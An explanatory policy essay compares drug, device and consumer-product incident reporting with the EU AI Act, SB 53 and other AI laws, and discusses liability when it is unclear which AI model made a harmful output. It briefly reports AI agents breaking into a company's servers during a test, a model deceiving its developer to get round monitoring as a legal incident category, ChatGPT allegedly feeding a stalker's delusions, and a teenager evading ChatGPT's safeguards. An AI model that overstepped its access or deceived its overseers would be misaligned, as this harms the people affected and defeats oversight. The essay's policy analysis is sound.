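When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, a drug company must often tell the regulator before anyone knows whether the medicine was the cause, and sometimes before anyone knows which company made the medicine. Makers of medical devices and consumer products have similar duties. The newer AI laws also require reports of some incidents, but they don't cover most misuse reports.

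### Medicines: four elements and a presumption

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies an international standard for these reports, which took effect in the EU in March 2026. Under EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), a company can submit a report to a regulator once it has four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspect medicine
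- a harmful event, or certain other problems such as an overdose.

"Identifiable" means only that there is evidence the person exists. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough. A reporter may stay anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person sent the report, but a social media username alone does not show this. A claim that "twenty patients" fell ill is not yet a case, because the company cannot link the illness to a particular person. If an element is missing, the company must try to get it.

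The daughter's report to the image generator's developer would pass a test like this because it has a victim, a reporter, a suspect product and a harmful event. She would not have to prove that the generator made the picture.

When a patient or doctor volunteers a report, the company does not have to decide whether the medicine caused the illness. The guideline treats the report as implying that the sender suspects the medicine, even if the sender does not say so. If the illness is serious and the product's label does not mention it, the company must report it within 15 calendar days. Serious illnesses include those that kill, threaten life, disable or put someone in hospital. The 15 days begin when any employee or contractor, including call-centre staff, has enough information to recognise the four elements.

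A more unusual rule covers published cases in which the doctor names the active substance but not the brand. If several companies sell that substance, each should presume that the patient took its own product, unless it can rule this out. Each should also note in its report that the brand is unidentified.

An older version of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* lets a company exclude ownership of a reported product based on its name, active substance, form, batch number or route of administration. The company can also rely on the country if it never sold the product there, except for travel medicines. The principle still applies and, according to *EMA clarification on the download of SARs from EudraVigilance*, also determines which cases companies have to copy from the EU's shared database into their own records. EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline*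 (2026) keeps the EU's own guidance in force wherever the international standard leaves a point to regional rules.

The presumption means that several companies may report the same patient. EMA expects this and lists it among the common causes of duplicate reports.

### Judging the cause afterwards

Doctors and regulators assess causation separately from reporting, often with a scoring system. The best known, the Naranjo scale, dates from 1981 and has ten questions. A total of 9 or more means the medicine "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 "probably", 1 to 4 "possibly", and 0 or less means the link is "doubtful".

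Alanazi and Alanazi (2026), in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, scored the case of a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history. He became depressed about two weeks after his daily dose of semaglutide, a diabetes drug, rose from 3 to 7 milligrams. He recovered on antidepressants while still taking semaglutide. His doctors then stopped the drug and, with his consent, restarted it two weeks later. The depression returned as the dose went back up to 7 milligrams and lifted after they stopped it permanently.

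| Question | Points for yes / no | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 / −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 / −1 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 |
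| Did the blood contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
| Had the patient reacted to the drug this way before? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **7 (probable)** |

The total score of 7 is less certain than it looks because about a quarter of the earlier semaglutide was still in the man's body when he restarted, and his depression score had already risen from 5 to 12 before the dose went up again. Alanazi and Alanazi therefore call the restart supportive evidence rather than confirmation, but they keep the total at 7. Removing the two points for the restart would lower the total to 5, which is still "probable", and also removing the point for the higher dose would lower it to 4, which is "possible".

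The score could also be higher. The doctors looked for other causes and found none that fitted well, yet they gave no points for the question about other causes. A firm "no" to that question would have raised the total to 9, which counts as "definite". Careful readers could therefore put this patient in any of three categories.

Two cases in the same category can rest on different evidence. *Suspected Sildenafil-Induced Immune Hemolytic Anemia Precipitating Acute Kidney Injury Requiring Hemodialysis* gives its case 5 points, also "probable", although the patient never restarted the drug. The points came from the timing, the improvement after the patient stopped the drug and the absence of another cause.

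An AI developer could borrow the question about other causes, since a reported picture may have come from another model or an ordinary photo editor. The questions about stopping and restarting the drug don't apply to a fraud that happened once. The scale also depends on knowing which drug the patient took, whereas the main doubt in a disputed misuse report is usually which model was used.

### Medical devices: "reasonably suggests"

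The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a similarly low threshold for devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the US government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), requires a report when information from any source "reasonably suggests" that a device may have played a part in someone's death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could well lead to such harm if it happened again. According to FindLaw's copy of the rules, "any information" can meet this test.

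*Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) normally gives a device manufacturer 30 calendar days to report, starting when any employee becomes aware of a reportable event. The deadline is five working days if the FDA has asked for faster reports or if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

Under the same definitions, a device can contribute to an injury through user error. A manufacturer therefore cannot ignore a death just because a nurse pressed the wrong button. AI developers often respond to misuse reports by saying that the user broke their terms, as xAI did over Grok. Under a rule like the FDA's, they would still have a duty to report.

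A manufacturer may decide not to report in three situations:

- A person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude from the information that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm.
- The information was wrong and no device-related event took place.
- Another company made the device.

In the first two situations, the manufacturer must keep a record of its reasons, which an FDA inspector can later check. In the third, it must forward the information to the FDA with a letter explaining that it did not make the device, so a report sent to the wrong company still reaches the regulator. Hospitals normally report a serious injury to the manufacturer, but they report it to the FDA if they do not know who made the device, according to Greenlight Guru, which sells software to device makers.

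Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute ...* (2013), a report "is not necessarily an admission" that the device contributed to the event. A company can therefore tell the regulator about a suspicion while still disputing it, although the rule does not stop an injured patient's lawyer from using the facts in the report.

The FDA also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and to include in its report whatever it could learn by contacting the reporter or testing the device. If the report is incomplete, the manufacturer has to explain why and describe what it did to find the missing information.

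### Consumer products: ten days, then 24 hours

US companies that make, import or sell consumer products, such as toys and heaters, must report possible dangers to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Companies must also report products that break certain safety rules.

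A company that is unsure may investigate first. Part 1115 of title 16 of the federal regulations allows it a reasonable time, normally no more than ten working days. After that, the commission assumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. The 24 hours for reporting then start, even if the company never investigated. As with devices, a company can report a product while denying that it is defective.

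An AI developer that has not searched its logs can truthfully tell a victim that it knows of no involvement by its model. Under the consumer-product rule, that answer would protect the developer for only about two weeks.

### What the AI laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the device rules. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

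The duty covers few or no systems yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the deadlines. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

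California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds
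- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

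| Law or code | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cyberattack; 2 for critical infrastructure | Legal duty since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
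| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Set by the state's own law | 1 January 2027 |

Wei and Heim also describe a much broader rule in China, in force since August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI there must give users a way to report problems, and they must tell the government about illegal content.

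### Three reports under each set of rules

Suppose three reports arrive on the same day. A woman has found a fake nude of herself online. A man has paid £8,000 to a caller who sounded like his son. A company has found that an AI agent broke into its servers and copied files, but does not know whose agent it was.

The medicine, device and consumer-product rules do not apply to these cases. The first three rows of the table show what would happen if a regulator used the same tests for AI models.

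| Rules | Sexual deepfake of an adult | Voice-cloning fraud | Intrusion by an unidentified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, by analogy | Reportable if she names a suspect model; 15 days if the harm is medically serious | Reportable if he names a suspect model, but financial loss is not medically serious | No suspect product yet, so the company that receives the report must try to identify one |
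| Devices, by analogy | 30 days if the picture may have contributed to death or serious injury | Same test, which a purely financial loss fails | Same test; a victim who does not know the maker could report to the regulator |
| Consumer products, by analogy | Within 24 hours if there is an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Probably not reportable | Depends on what the servers control |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because image generators are not normally high-risk | No, for the same reason | No, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system |
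| EU code of practice | Perhaps, within 15 days, if the model poses systemic risk | Probably not | Yes, within 5 days of the developer learning of its model's role, if the breach is serious and the model is covered |
| California, New York and probably Illinois | No | No | Only if it causes injury or catastrophic harm, or involves the right kind of deception |

The deepfake is a borderline case under the EU code. It could seriously harm the woman's mental health or breach her fundamental rights, but many image generators are too small to count as models with systemic risk. If the picture showed a child, a US provider that knew of it would have to report it to NCMEC. China's rule could apply to the picture of the adult if it is illegal there.

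None of the AI laws is likely to require a report about the £8,000 fraud. This is a large gap because such small frauds may be common. A thousand victims could lose £8 million in total without any single case coming close to California's threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm to many people from one model should count as one incident or many. A developer that could combine cases with the same pattern might notice something worth reporting that no individual victim could see.

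The intrusion is the case most likely to require a report, but only from a company that knows the agent was its own. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found the link a week after the attack ended, so a five-day deadline would have begun only then. It is also unclear whether the EU's duty covers a research prototype never put on the market. In California, a lawyer might argue that the agents' behaviour fell outside the definition because nobody was hurt, or because it happened during a test. The second argument would be weaker, since the test was designed to measure the agents' hacking ability, not to make them deceive OpenAI.

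The company that suffered the intrusion has no duty under these AI laws. If the intruder reached personal data covered by EU privacy law, the company normally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, even if it doesn't know who the intruder was. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Wei and Heim note that SB 53 also created a way for the public to report incidents to California's government. A victim could use it even without a suspect.

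When a misuse report is disputed, the main weakness of the AI laws is that their deadlines depend on what the developer knows about its own model. A developer that does not investigate may never learn enough to have to report. One remedy, based on the consumer-product rule, is to give the developer ten working days and then treat it as knowing what a reasonable search would have found. That search could be limited to the account names and dates in the misuse report.

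### Would low thresholds fill the databases with noise?

A low threshold produces many reports of harm that the product did not cause. The FDA accepts this, but on the page for MAUDE, its public database of device reports, it warns that the reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, unverified or biased. It adds that the reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs or show that one device is more dangerous than another. Many events go unreported, and the database does not record how many people use each device without trouble.

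Reports about semaglutide could be misleading if taken at face value. Alanazi and Alanazi cite an analysis of the FDA's database of reports about medicines, in which the odds that a report mentioned depression were 1.87 times as high for semaglutide as for other drugs. In an analysis of clinical trials, however, depressive symptoms serious enough to need evaluation occurred in 2.8% of patients on semaglutide and 4.1% of those on placebo. The trials are better evidence about the average patient, but the reports could still point to a rare reaction in vulnerable people that an average would hide.

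Publicity can distort the ratio as well. Suppose that 1,000 misuse reports name model A, and 200 of them concern fake nudes. Another 9,000 reports name other models, and 900 of those concern fake nudes. The reporting odds ratio for model A is

(200 / 800) / (900 / 8,100) = 2.25.

If a newspaper story about model A prompts 200 more victims to report old pictures and name that model, the ratio doubles to 4.5, even though nobody has made another picture and some victims may have named the wrong model. EMA calls this "stimulated reporting" and still counts such reports, because publicity can also lead people to report real harm they had kept to themselves.

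These figures are a reason why a regulator should not rank AI developers by the number of reports about them. Developers that make reporting easy would also look worse in such a ranking. The reports are more useful as leads. Ten complaints that describe the same trick for getting past a filter could justify testing that filter, even if nobody can confirm which model made any of the ten pictures.

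Staff who spend their day on weak reports may miss a strong one. The medicine rules reduce this risk by requiring four elements in each report and giving priority to cases that are both serious and unexpected. An AI database could also label each link as known or potential. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that already does this for the technical causes of AI failures.

Fear of punishment may be a bigger problem than noise. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems successfully combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible. They model a voluntary system on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines. An AI developer might share doubtful cases more readily with a body that cannot fine it. But a voluntary system would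 not replace mandatory reports of serious harm, since a developer could choose not to report harm it wanted to hide.

### Is it fair to presume ownership?

Suppose 40 image generators could have made the fake nude. If each is equally likely, a developer that presumes the picture came from its own model will be wrong 97.5% of the time. If every generator's developer reported the picture to the regulator, at least 39 of the 40 reports would name the wrong model.

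Drug companies can accept such a presumption partly because they only have to record and report the case. Neither step makes them liable for compensation, which courts decide under other rules. They also start with much better information, because someone has already identified the active substance. A victim's report that "an AI" made a picture is more like a doctor's report that "a painkiller" harmed a patient, with no drug named.

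An open-weight model is a good parallel to a drug's active substance, because many companies can run copies of the same model, just as many can sell the same drug. If a detector suggests that a picture came from Stable Diffusion, every app that offers Stable Diffusion is in a position like that of a company selling an unbranded medicine. The presumption would be reasonable for those apps, since the evidence points to the model they offer.

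Searching without such evidence would take too much staff time. If a manual search took half an hour, 40 companies would need 20 hours in total to search for one picture. A thousand such reports a month would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 125 full-time staff. Anyone who wanted to disrupt the companies could send a thousand false reports.

Developers could rule themselves out quickly in many cases, using grounds similar to those for medicines:

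| Ground for excluding a medicine | Counterpart for an AI model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Active substance | The model that a watermark or other strong evidence identifies | Often missing |
| Form or route of administration | Type of output: a company that offers only voice generation did not make the picture | Another tool may have altered the output |
| Batch number | Date: the picture was online before the model's release | Copies may carry the wrong date |
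| Country of sale | Places where the service is available | Users can disguise their location |

A developer that could not exclude itself on these grounds could still search automatically. A victims' organisation could send the 40 companies a digital fingerprint of the picture, as StopNCII.org does with platforms, and each company would compare it with its stored outputs. This would take seconds of computing time instead of half an hour of work. A company that found a match would preserve its records and investigate. The organisation would keep a single case file so a regulator would not count one picture 40 times.

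The presumption would then require a search, but it would not imply guilt or justify banning anyone's account. It would still affect companies unequally, because only those that keep fingerprints could find a match. A regulator could correct this by requiring commercial image services to keep fingerprints for a fixed period, which would intrude less on users' privacy than keeping the pictures themselves.

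## What courts do when the producer cannot be identified

A drug company that presumes a medicine was its own has to file a report. If a court made the same presumption, the company might have to pay for an injury from a rival's product. Courts therefore normally require the injured person to show whose product caused the harm, and have made only narrow exceptions.

### Two hunters and one shot

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California restated the ordinary rule that a claimant must show that the defendant's act, or something the defendant controlled, caused the injury. In most civil cases, the claimant must prove this is more likely than not. The daughter's father could not win against a developer by proving only that some AI model had made the picture of the car.

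The best-known exception comes from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it. Each hunter had a 50% chance of being responsible, so under the ordinary rule the injured man would have lost against both, even though one of them had shot him. The court held both hunters liable for the whole loss unless one could prove that the shot was not his.

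Lawyers call this alternative liability. It seems fair in *Summers* because both hunters had been careless towards the victim and both were in court, so the one who shot him could not escape liability.

### A drug that 200 firms made

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour, which she blamed on the drug. So many years had passed that neither she nor the drug companies could find out which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 firms had sold DES, and only five were before the court in her appeal. The court refused to apply alternative liability in its usual form, because the firm responsible might not be among the five.

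The judges voted four to three to create market-share liability instead. If a claimant sues firms that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay for the loss in proportion to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. The ruling allowed her case to go to trial but did not decide that DES had caused her tumour.

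Suppose that firms A, B and C sold 60%, 25% and 15% of a drug, and that a woman who cannot identify the maker has lost $1 million. If she sues only A and B, A pays $600,000, B pays $250,000, and she bears the remaining $150,000 herself. Under alternative liability, A and B would owe her the full million. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each firm owes only its own share, even if, as the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet notes, the claimant recovers less than her whole loss. She also could not sue just any one firm, because the same court had held in 1985 that 10% of the market was not a substantial share.

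The rule makes more sense across many cases than in one. If 100 women each lost $1 million and all of them sued A, A would pay $60 million in total, roughly the harm its own pills had done. But in any single case, B and C probably had nothing to do with the injury. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a firm could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not to have played no part.

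New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), when nearly 500 DES cases were pending in the state. Its highest court set each firm's liability by its share of the national market, which spared judges from working out a separate market for every claimant. According to LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a summary for law students, a firm that sold DES for use in pregnancy is liable even if it proves that it did not make the claimant's pills. If B could prove this in the example, it would owe nothing in California but still owe $250,000 in New York. The New York court based liability on the risk each firm had created for the public as a whole.

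### How far other courts have followed

Only a minority of US states have accepted market-share liability in any form. Washington, Wisconsin and Florida adopted their own versions for DES. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley*, a law review note, discusses the Florida case. Courts in Illinois, Iowa, Missouri and Ohio rejected it even for DES. In 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court chose a rule closer to *Summers*, under which any DES maker could have to pay the whole loss unless it proved that its pills were not the cause.

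New York has kept its market-share rule narrow. A later New York ruling, reproduced by Law.co, quotes *Hymowitz* as calling DES a "singular case". In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued gun makers for careless marketing, and New York's highest court refused to divide the losses by market share. The court pointed out that guns are not identical, that investigators can often identify the maker, and that a company's sales do not show how carelessly it marketed its guns.

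### Why market shares fit AI badly

All of the court's objections in *Hamilton* apply to AI models too. DES had one formula, so a firm that sold twice as many pills created about twice as much risk. Image generators have different safeguards. Suppose that companies A, B and C produce 60, 25 and 15 million pictures a month, and that C has much weaker filters:

| Company | Share of all pictures | Fake nudes per million pictures | Fake nudes a month | Share of fake nudes |
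|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 60 | 9% |
| B | 25% | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| C | 15% | 40 | 600 | 88% |

If a victim of an untraced fake lost $1 million, dividing liability by market share would make A pay $600,000, although there is only about a 9% chance that its model made the picture. C would pay $150,000, even though its model very probably made the picture. A rule like this would also give C little reason to improve its filters.

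A court could divide the loss by each company's share of the fakes instead. But it would need to know how often each model produced them on the day in question, and the companies hold most of that information. Open-weight models make this harder because nobody counts the pictures people make with them on their own computers.

The user's role also differs. Sindell's mother took DES as her doctor prescribed, whereas someone who makes a fake nude usually intends to do wrong. That person should be the first to pay, and making the developer pay is fair only if it was also at fault, for example because it ignored warnings about a filter.

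Apps that run the same open-weight model are the closest parallel to DES, but even they may each add their own filters. *Summers* is a better guide when the evidence leaves only two or three possible developers, as the Tennessee teenagers allege in their suit over Grok. A court would still have to find that each of those developers had been careless towards the victims and that no other model could have made the images.

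In many AI cases, a search of the right records could identify the model. A court should therefore order that search before it considers dividing the loss among companies that may be innocent.

### What the new European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble says this includes software used over the internet, and that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

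Suppose a woman develops depression after someone uses an app to make a fake nude of her. Her case might go like this:

1. She sues the app company and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as metadata naming the app and a doctor's diagnosis.
2. She asks the court to order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, such as logs and tests of its filters. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
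3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the app is defective and her injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If the company does disclose its evidence but technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. She must first show that what she wants the court to presume is likely.

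The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

They help much less if the woman does not know which app to sue. The directive has no market-share rule, and a claimant who can show only that one of 40 generators made a picture has not shown that any particular one probably did. If a detector points fairly strongly to one developer, she could argue that identifying whose model made the picture is part of proving the causal link. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument works.

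The rules on supply chains may be more useful to a victim. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into its product, so a victim who knows which app was involved does not need to find out whose model it used. If she cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor of the product to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

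Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. An invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself. The woman's depression could therefore qualify, but the £8,000 a man lost to a caller with a cloned voice would not. A company whose servers an AI agent broke into could not claim, because only individuals can.

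### Which products and countries it covers

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May. Models already on the market by then stay under the old rules, though lawyers will probably argue about whether a large update makes an old model a new product.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had published drafts and the other 12 had not. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

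These delays matter to victims because one private party normally cannot sue another under an EU directive until national law provides for it. A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there.

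The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving fault, but later withdrew it. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure for high-risk AI systems even before a lawsuit began, though image generators are not normally high-risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

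Under the *Norwich Pharmacal* decision of 1973, an English court can order someone who became mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer before the victim sues. The daughter could ask for such an order if the evidence tied the picture to the developer's model. The developer could then give her the account holder's details on a judge's authority instead of deciding alone whether to trust her.

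### Keeping evidence after promising to delete it

A court order cannot recover a log that the developer has deleted. In US federal courts, a company must start preserving relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. If electronic records are permanently lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling a jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

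The daughter asks for a ban and a name, so her message may not create this duty. A letter from her lawyer demanding compensation probably would. By then the log might be gone, so a developer should preserve the few relevant records when the first credible report arrives.

Victims can sue long after most logs have been deleted. Under the new directive, a victim has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she cannot identify the company, the three years may not start, although her claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A developer that deletes chats after 30 days could face a claim years after deleting its best evidence.

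But users also have a right to expect companies to delete their conversations. EU privacy law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and lets people ask for it to be erased. It makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, but that hardly justifies keeping everyone's conversations in case somebody sues. In the United States, a company that breaks its own promise to delete data risks being accused of deceiving its customers.

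A copyright case showed how sharply these duties can conflict. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as possible evidence. OpenAI had told users that it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, but it had to keep newly deleted ones until that September. The order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

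Most misuse reports don't require anything that broad. The developer can copy the records that match a picture, phrase or account, restrict who can open the copies, and set a date for deciding whether it still needs them. It should state in its privacy policy that a legal dispute can delay deletion.

### Warning people after the sale

A manufacturer can also have a duty to warn people about a danger that it discovers after selling a product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many judges follow, asks four questions:

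- Does the seller know, or should it know, that the product poses a substantial risk?
- Can the seller identify the people who need a warning, and are they probably unaware of the risk?
- Can the warning reach them, and can they act on it?
- Is the risk serious enough to justify the cost of warning them?

Not every state accepts this duty. For AI, the question about identifying people is often the hardest, because a developer can email its users but does not know whom a fraudster will call next. A general notice that people are using cloned voices for hospital scams might help a little, but fixing the model would usually help more. The directive gives developers a reason to fix it, since a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Its preamble also says that an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, which should reassure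 a developer that fears a fix will be taken as an admission of a defect.

A warning is much more practical when the person at risk has written to the developer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions about her. Her claims include failure to warn. She says OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither restricted his account nor followed up. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is right, OpenAI knew who was in danger and could have found the user's account, so uncertain attribution does not explain why it did not act.

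### "The user misused it"

Developers often answer such lawsuits by blaming the user. The leading example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn about its dangers, and was negligent.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In a filing quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI also argued that the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had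 used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Under California law, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less extreme fault by the injured person can reduce the compensation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. If so, OpenAI will find it hard to call his use unforeseeable, though it can still argue that he ignored the help it offered. Both sides rely on counts from the same conversations, so the court will need the full record to judge either side's argument.

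The defence is weaker against people who never used the product. The daughter's father did not agree to any terms of use and misused nothing. The EU directive explicitly allows a court to reduce compensation because of the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party's act contributed to the harm. The victim must still prove a defect, and the directive is less clear on this point. It requires manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, but the preamble's examples are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, not fraud. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an image generator to refuse a picture of a damaged car, but this argument would be harder to make about a tool that undresses people in photographs.

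The misuse defence also tends to settle whose system was used. When a developer says a user broke its rules, as xAI has said about Grok, it usually accepts that the user was on its service. But OpenAI can hardly blame a customer in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were its own.

More rulings on misuse may come from San Francisco, where OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

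### Should whoever controls the evidence bear the doubt?

Two California cases suggest that the party with the evidence should sometimes have to explain what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient was injured while unconscious during an operation and could not say who had hurt him. The court required the doctors and nurse to explain what they had done. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would also have been a witness. The hotel therefore had to prove that its failure to provide one had not caused the deaths.

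Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer can find out whether its model was involved, and the victim cannot.
2. The developer decides how long the evidence lasts.
3. If missing evidence counts against developers, they will keep better evidence.
4. It is fairer for a careless company to bear the remaining doubt than for an innocent victim.

The claim about access to evidence holds for a chatbot or image generator that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model on a stranger's laptop, where the developer knows as little as the victim. In *Sindell*, the drug companies had no better evidence than the women did, so the case does not support extending the claim to open-weight models. The court shifted the burden for other reasons, including the companies' greater ability to absorb the cost.

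Developers do not fully control how long they keep records, since privacy law and their own promises require some deletion. But deleting logs on a fixed schedule is different from losing them after a report, so a court should ask when and why the records disappeared. As an example with invented numbers, suppose other evidence gives a 30% chance that a developer's model made a picture, and the relevant logs disappear after the complaint arrives. If a developer whose model made the picture would lose them 20% of the time and an uninvolved one 5% of the time, the chance rises to 63%. If a routine schedule would have deleted them in either case, it stays at 30%.

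Penalties for missing evidence could also lead developers to store every conversation indefinitely, which would reduce users' privacy. Penalising developers only for evidence lost after a credible report would avoid most of this. Some companies might instead keep as little as possible, so that they have nothing to preserve when a report arrives. Requiring them to keep picture fingerprints for a fixed period would make this harder.

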